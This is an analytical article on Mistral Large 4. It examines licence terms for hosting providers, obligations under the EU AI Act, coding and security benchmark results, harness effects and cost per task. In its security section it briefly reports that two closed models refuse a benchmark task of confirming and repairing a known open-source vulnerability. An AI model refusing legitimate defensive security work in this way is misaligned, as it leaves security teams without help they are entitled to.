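Large 4 is less open than Large 3 for cloud providers. They may download and test the model, but they can't sell access to it without an agreement with Mistral, and the terms of such agreements don't seem to be public. This restriction affects European and American providers alike, and small providers have less to offer in a negotiation. It also weakens the sovereignty argument for customers who can't afford a server, because they can buy access only from Mistral or companies it has approved. These customers have replaced dependence on a foreign supplier with dependence on a single European company that controls who can sell access.

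A customer may be able to get around this by renting bare GPU servers from a cloud provider and installing the weights itself. The customer would then operate the model and the provider would only supply machines, which does not look like a model service under KIberblick's summary. The case is less clear if the provider also installs and maintains the model.

A university can use the model for research and teaching, publish modified versions and let students run experiments on it. It is less clear whether a university computing centre can offer Large 4 to other universities. This resembles a model service, because the other universities are third parties with full control over their inputs, but the licence requirement covers commercial use. The centre could probably offer a free academic service, but probably not one that charges companies for access. For research on how training data shapes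 a model, a better choice would be a model such as Apertus, whose developers published the programs to rebuild the data.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied to developers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). This gives a bank that wants to assess loan applications with Large 4 more time to comply, but it doesn't postpone Mistral's duties as the model's developer.

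These duties depend on the licence and on the model's size:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | yes | no | yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of the training content | yes | yes | yes |
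| Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | no | no | yes |

Large 4 probably doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption, which requires a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 disqualify a model if its licence requires a separate commercial licence for specific uses, as Large 4's does for hosting companies. Large 3's Apache licence has no such requirement. Mistral has therefore probably lost the exemption by changing the licence, but the loss is small because a serious developer needs most of these documents anyway.

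The Act imposes more duties on models with systemic risk, and no licence exempts a model from them. It presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. The estimate for Large 4, roughly 0.7 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, spans that threshold.

The legal count is cumulative, and under the Commission's guidelines it includes reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as pre-training. At the rates estimated for Large 4's reinforcement learning, a month of it adds between 2% and 22% of the threshold, depending on how much computation went into reading and attention. If pre-training ended just below the threshold, the later stages could have pushed the total over it. Mistral knows its total far better than any outsider does. The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, based either on the hardware or on the number of parameters and tokens.

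A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. The guidelines expect developers to estimate the total compute before a large pre-training run begins. If Mistral expected to exceed the threshold, its notification was due well before the preview in October. Mistral may argue in the notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

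Even if Large 4 stays below the threshold, the Commission could still designate it on the basis of other criteria, including its capabilities, number of parameters and reach among businesses. It would be a plausible candidate, because Mistral advertises it as one of the strongest models in the world at finding and reproducing security flaws, and nobody can withdraw the published weights.

It is unknown whether Mistral has notified the Commission about Large 4. A developer does not have to announce a notification, although the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Some of Mistral's actions resemble the stricter duties. It let security experts and state authorities attack the model before the release, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which has a chapter on evaluating and reducing systemic risks. But a careful developer might do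 both for a model below the threshold, so neither shows whether Large 4 is above it.

Mistral must publish a summary of the training content regardless of the amount of computation or the licence. The summary has to follow a Commission template and be public by the time the model goes on the market. Offering paid access through a server counts as putting it on the market, as does offering a download, so the deadline for Large 4 was probably 6 October rather than 29 October. It is unclear whether Mistral has met it.

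In the template, the developer lists the main public datasets and the most heavily used websites, and states whether it used licensed, user or synthetic data. Copyright holders would learn a good deal more from this than from the single sentence in Mistral's announcement. It would barely narrow the estimate of the training run's size, because Large 4 almost certainly falls in the form's top range for the amount of text, which has no upper limit.

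## What the tests show about the design and the training

Large 4, a sparse model trained on about 4,000 GPUs, was roughly level with the best downloadable models at coding when Mistral released its weights at the end of October 2026, but behind them on a broader mix of tasks. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), and that model is well ahead of Large 4 on both.

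Most of the evidence comes from Artificial Analysis and from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents and runs a private coding test.

| Test | Who ran it | Version of Large 4 | Large 4 | Best other open model | A closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5 | Artificial Analysis | released, high mode | 26 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| Coding Agent Index | Artificial Analysis | released | 48% | GLM-5.3, about the same | none in Mistral's chart |
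| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Artificial Analysis | released | 41% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% | Claude Mythos 5.1, 60.9% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition | released | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% | Claude Fable 5.2, 49.1% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Artificial Analysis, privately | preview | 61.7% | GLM-5.3, 61% | none in Mistral's chart |
| Cyber Index | Artificial Analysis | released | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 57% | not comparable because of refusals |
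| Dense200 (images) | Mistral | preview | 42% | not given | GPT-6 Astra, 41% |

### The broad index

Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index two days before the weights came out. Version 5 combines nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. In the science group, agents carry out 70 research tasks in a terminal and work on 40 hard physics questions. About 60% of the index now depends on private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to train on the tests, accidentally or deliberately.

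The released Large 4 scores 26 in its high reasoning mode and 23 in medium, and the preview scores 25, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, a comparison of the company's models updated in late November or after. When version 5 of the index came out, the best models with published weights were GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, both at 32. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small closed model, scored 36. Artificial Analysis has revised the index slightly since then, so a difference of a point or two between October and later scores would mean little. The gaps of 6 points to GLM-5.3 and 20 to Kimi K3.1 Pro are probably real.

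Maier found Large 4 tenth of 23 models in early November and points out that Mistral's own model card shows it behind the leading Chinese open models. The preview announcement was worded more cleverly, claiming a large lead over open models from the US and Europe but only "competitive" performance against the strongest ones worldwide.

Coding makes up a quarter of the index. If Large 4 and GLM-5.3 code equally well, the 6-point gap must come from the other three groups, where GLM-5.3 would lead by about 8 points on average. That is plausible, since Mistral says it spent the weeks before the release on coding and cybersecurity.

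### Best open model for coding?

Mistral called Large 4 the "best open-weight model for coding" on the day of the release, on the strength of very small margins.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Large 4 scored 41%, GLM-5.3 40%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 31% and Kimi K3 21%. The test has 66 tasks, so Large 4's lead over GLM-5.3 is two thirds of a task. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, so the standard error of a 41% score is between about 3.5 and 6 points, depending on how often the three attempts give the same result.

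FrontierCode 2.0 is harder. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks from real open-source projects, graded on whether a maintainer would accept the change. An attempt that fails any essential check scores zero, and one that passes them all scores between 70% and 100%. Large 4 scored 19.7%, so between about 20% and 28% of its attempts passed every essential check. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 19.3%, GLM-5.3 17.8% and Kimi K3 17.3%. The test has 132 tasks, so Large 4's lead over DeepSeek amounts to about half a task.

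Mistral's chart also gives DeepSeek a score of 19.3%, a Cognition figure far below the 28% that Artificial Analysis measured for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 on the same tasks. The two companies run the models with different software, but their scores for closed models are close. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% with Cognition and 46% with Artificial Analysis, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and 42%. It is more likely that Cognition used an older DeepSeek version or a lower reasoning setting. Mistral's FrontierCode chart omits the "1017" that appears in its Terminal-Bench chart. If Cognition did test an older version, Large 4 came first only because the chart used an outdated DeepSeek model.

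Large 4 scores far below the best closed models. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 49.1% for Fable 5.2, two and a half times Large 4's score. But Large 4 is a big step forward among Western open models. Cognition said on 27 October that open models had a long way to go and Western ones even further, and Beam 1.0, from the American company Reflection AI, scored only 2.9%.

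Human graders also rated Large 4's code above that of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but below that of Claude Opus. Surge AI annotators scored answers from the preview and three other models from 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 averaged 4.22, the preview 3.74, GLM-5.3 3.60 and Kimi K3 3.59. Graders then compared the released model's answers with other models' in pairs. They preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 in 64% of cases, to Kimi K3 in 64%, to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 56% and to Claude Opus 5.5 in 22%. Mistral's chart doesn't show the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, 64% would be a clear preference, but 56% could easily be chance. Mistral took part in both comparisons, so somebody else should repeat them.

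Mistral's charts all omit Kimi K3.1 Pro. This was defensible on 29 October, because the model's weights were not yet public. It scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any open or closed model Artificial Analysis measured for the new index. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports a score of 25.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, also from Artificial Analysis' run. Amplifying's *Coding Models Index* lists GLM-5.4 as Z.ai's new flagship in November, so the tie with GLM-5.3 is now a tie with an older model.

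### Why the coding index fell from 49.8% to 48%

The Coding Agent Index is the average of three test scores. Mistral reported that the preview scored 61.7% on DeepSWE, 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about how an existing program works) and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench. These scores average 49.8%. The released model did much better on Terminal-Bench, but its index was lower, at 48%.

The reason is almost certainly a change in the tests. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that the company changed the index twice that autumn:

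| Index version | In use | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | September to October | DeepSWE 1.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0, SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| 2.0 | October to November | FrontierCode 1.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0, SWE-Atlas-QnA with new grading |
| 2.1 | since November | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1, SWE-Atlas-QnA with new grading |

The preview's 49.8% matches version 1.5 exactly. The released model's 48% almost certainly comes from version 2.0, which started in October, because Mistral published the score on 29 October. The only alternatives are that Artificial Analysis switched in the last two days of the month or that Mistral used a score from before the switch. Version 2.1 came too late. It also doesn't fit the numbers, because with 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0 and about 41% on Terminal-Bench, Large 4 would have needed 83% on SWE-Atlas-QnA to reach 48%.

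The numbers do fit version 2.0. If Large 4 still scored about 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA, its score on FrontierCode 1.1 would be 3 × 48 − 41 − 59.4 = 43.6%. Cognition published results for several models on both versions of FrontierCode:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
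| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 43.6% (inferred) | 19.7% | −23.9 |

Large 4's inferred drop is within the range of the others, and there is no reason to think the model got worse at anything. The new grading of SWE-Atlas-QnA could have moved that score a few points either way, which would change the inferred 43.6% by the same amount.

The 49.8% and 48% figures therefore shouldn't be compared. If the index had not changed, the Terminal-Bench gain alone would have added about 4 points. The tie with GLM-5.3 is more trustworthy, because Mistral compares the two models on the same chart. Mistral wrote that they were "effectively tied". Nolan reports that Mistral made a less cautious claim the same day, that Large 4 narrowly beats every other open model on the index.

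### The software around the model

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its task, runs its commands, limits how much of the output it receives, and ends the attempt. If a harness cuts off long error messages, for instance, a model that relies on them will do worse. A model may also do better with editing tools that resemble the ones used in its reinforcement learning.

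The choice of harness can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose model A solves 60% of the tasks in one harness and model B solves 57%, but in another harness A solves 54% and B solves 61%. Someone making a chart from several sources can then put either model ahead by choosing which figures to use.

Mistral's DeepSWE chart for the preview mixes scores from different sources. It puts Large 4 at 62%, GLM-5.3 at 61%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 at 57%, Qwen 3.8 Max at 51% and Beam at 44%. Franzen found that the figures for GLM-5.3, Qwen and Beam match an announcement by Reflection AI, which used its own comparison set-up. DeepSeek's figure matches an Artificial Analysis result with Codex as the harness. Large 4's score comes from Artificial Analysis' private tests.

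Franzen adds that the results differ on the public DeepSWE leaderboard when it shows the best published configuration of each model. According to Epoch AI, all the leaderboard's current entries use the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, and run the full set of tasks four times, with a separate entry for each reasoning level. A common harness is fairer than a mixture, although it may still suit some models better than others.

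Mistral's figures may still be right, and the preview probably was about as good as GLM-5.3 on DeepSWE. But the lead of 0.7 points is equivalent to less than one of the test's 113 tasks, and differences between harnesses can change scores by much more than that. The 18-point gap to Beam is harder to explain this way.

Artificial Analysis treats each row of its coding index as an agent with particular settings, not as a model, and recommends comparing scores only within one version of the index. A company choosing a model for its programmers should also test it in the harness they will use.

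### Security and images

The Cyber Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September with partners including IBM and NVIDIA, combines three tests of how well agents find and fix security flaws. In Mistral's own chart, the released Large 4 scores 51%, above Kimi K3 (41%) and GLM-5.3 (36%) but below MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (57%). This conflicts with Pierre Stock's statement to Nolan that Large 4 is the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular".

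In one of the three tests, the model must confirm a known flaw in open-source software and then repair it. Mistral reported 82% for the preview, the highest score of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task. If the index gives its three tests equal weight, a model that refuses one entirely cannot score above 67%.

Large 4's place near the top of the ranking therefore reflects what Mistral lets the model do as well as what it can do. The ranking is useful to a security team, which gets no help from a capable model that refuses. But it is weak evidence about the architecture or the training run, because a developer can change how often a model refuses with a small amount of late training. Maier makes a similar point.

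The preview also solved about 37 of the 40 exercises in Cybench (93%). This result doesn't depend on other models' refusals, but Mistral reported it itself.

Dense200 tests visual grounding, the ability to locate things in a picture. Mistral says the preview surpassed even the best closed models at this, and the evidence is a score of 42%, against 41% for GPT-6 Astra. If the test has 200 items, as its name suggests, the lead is two items. Still, the 1.6-billion-parameter image encoder did not prevent the preview from matching a leading closed model on this task. The result does not show how well Large 4 handles photographs of receipts or scanned contracts.

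### Price per token and cost per task

Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens, $0.07 for input tokens it has already cached and $2.10 for output tokens. Artificial Analysis combines such prices into one figure by assuming seven cached tokens and two new input tokens for each output token. For Large 4 this gives

(7 × 0.07 + 2 × 0.70 + 1 × 2.10) / 10 = $0.40 per million tokens.

This is cheap next to Claude Fable 5.2, which according to Amplifying costs $8 for input and $40 for output. Sparsity deserves some of the credit. Within Mistral's range, prices rise with size but not in proportion to the active parameters:

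| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Blended price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 4 | 6.5 billion | 119 billion | $0.10 |
| Large 3 | 41 billion | 675 billion | $0.29 |
| Large 4 | 49 billion | 1,050 billion | $0.40 |

Mistral charges about 40% more per token for Large 4 than for Large 3. The increase is larger than the growth in active parameters but smaller than the growth in total parameters. This is plausible because experts still take up expensive memory when they are idle. But Mistral can set prices as it likes, as it did with the half-price preview, so the increase may not reflect the cost of running the model.

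The cost of a finished task to a customer depends at least as much on how many tokens the model uses as on the price per token. The figures below are averages over the tasks in the Intelligence Index. The figures for the closed models date from October, while those for Mistral's models come from the slightly revised version of the index.

| Model and reasoning mode | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
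|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |
| Mistral Large 4, high | 26 | $2.06 |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 25 | $4.21 |
| Mistral Large 4, medium | 23 | $1.41 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 5 | $1.04 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4 | $0.04 |

By this measure, Large 4 is poor value. GPT-6.1 Sol scores more than twice as high for about 60% of the cost, and even Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort is better and cheaper than Large 4. Large 4's low price per token is therefore misleading for customers who don't need open weights. Those who do can't use either of the other models.

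At $0.40 per million tokens, Large 4's $2.06 per task pays for about 5 million tokens, assuming the token mix that Artificial Analysis uses. Small 4's $0.04 pays for about 400,000. Large 4 has 7.5 times as many active parameters as Small 4 and costs four times as much per token, but the biggest factor in the cost gap is that it uses about 13 times as many tokens. Small 4 may well save tokens by giving up early on hard tasks. It stops after less than two minutes, while Large 4 works for a quarter of an hour on average, which makes Large 4 look expensive by comparison.

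Among open models, Large 4 seems efficient at coding but expensive for other tasks. Mistral says it uses 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3 on the Coding Agent Index. That count includes tokens that are sent more than once, so the saving probably comes from fewer steps as well as shorter answers. On more general tasks, Nolan reports that the preview cost over four times as much as open models of similar intelligence. Halving that cost would still leave Large 4 about twice as expensive as those models, if their costs stayed the same and the newer version of the index gives a similar ratio.

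It is unclear how much of that cut comes from the model. If Artificial Analysis used the preview's full list prices of $1.36 and $4.18, the lower prices alone would reduce the $4.21 to between $2.10 and $2.20, almost exactly what the released model costs. If it used the discounted prices, which were nearly the same as today's, the released model must use only about half as many tokens. The time per task fell from 24.9 to 15 minutes, which could mean fewer tokens or faster servers. Mistral's claim of 30% fewer output tokens on Terminal-Bench suggests that lower prices and fewer tokens both contributed.

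The number of active parameters is also becoming a less reliable guide to how much computation a model does. GLM-5.4 runs the same 28 layers twice for each token, so it does roughly twice as much arithmetic as one would expect from its stored parameters.

### Architecture, computation or reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the most likely cause of the Terminal-Bench gain between the preview and the release, because the architecture did not change in between. The gain seems to be narrow. Terminal-Bench makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index, so a 13-point gain there would raise the index by 1.3 points, and the index rose from 25 to 26. Because of rounding, the actual increase could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 2 points, but in either case the other eight tests together barely moved.

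If the medium and high modes use the same parameters, the difference between them comes from longer reasoning, which adds 3 points and raises the cost by 46%. Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between its lowest and highest settings, at ten times the cost. A ranking of models at their maximum settings therefore partly measures how well they use extra computation after training, and that ability has little to do with how many experts they have.

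The architecture is much harder to judge. Small 4 uses 4 of 128 experts, as Large 4 does, but scores only 4 on the index, while Large 4 scores 26. Size surely explains part of the gap, but Large 4 is also seven months newer, and Mistral probably trained it on more and better data and did far more training on agent tasks. Large 3 would be a better comparison because it is closer in size and seems to have the same arrangement of experts, but Artificial Analysis lists no score for it on the current index. Even with a score, it would be hard to separate the effect of Large 4's 56% more parameters from that of a year of other improvements.

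Comparisons with other companies' models have the same weakness. Kimi K3 has more than twice as many parameters as Large 4, both active and total, yet Large 4 beats it on Terminal-Bench, on FrontierCode 2.0 and in the blind ratings. Large 4's fewer, larger experts could explain this, but so could differences in training. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 67% on Terminal-Bench, where K3 scored 21%. If Moonshot kept K3's architecture for K3.1 Pro, as the name suggests, then later training accounts for the 46-point gain, which is more than twice the difference between K3 and Large 4.

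Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro comes closest to a natural experiment on expert size, but comparing it with Large 4 gives very little evidence about the effect of that size. MiMo-V2.6-Pro is about as large as Large 4, and its predecessor has many more, smaller experts. MiMo-V2.6-Pro leads Large 4 by 5 points on the Cyber Index, but that index is sensitive to refusals, and Xiaomi used different data and a different form of reinforcement learning.

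Mistral Large 4 matched GLM-5.3 at coding with roughly 10^25 operations of training computation, as estimated from Mistral's hardware. This one result means that a company doesn't need one of the world's largest data centres to reach that level. It doesn't show that Mistral trained more efficiently than Z.ai, because there is no figure for GLM-5.3's training computation.

Only Mistral could separate the three causes properly, by training models that differ in just one of them. At full scale, each model would cost about as much to train as Large 4. Mistral very likely ran smaller versions of these experiments before it chose the design, and if it published the results, readers would learn more about the architecture from them than from any of the scores above.
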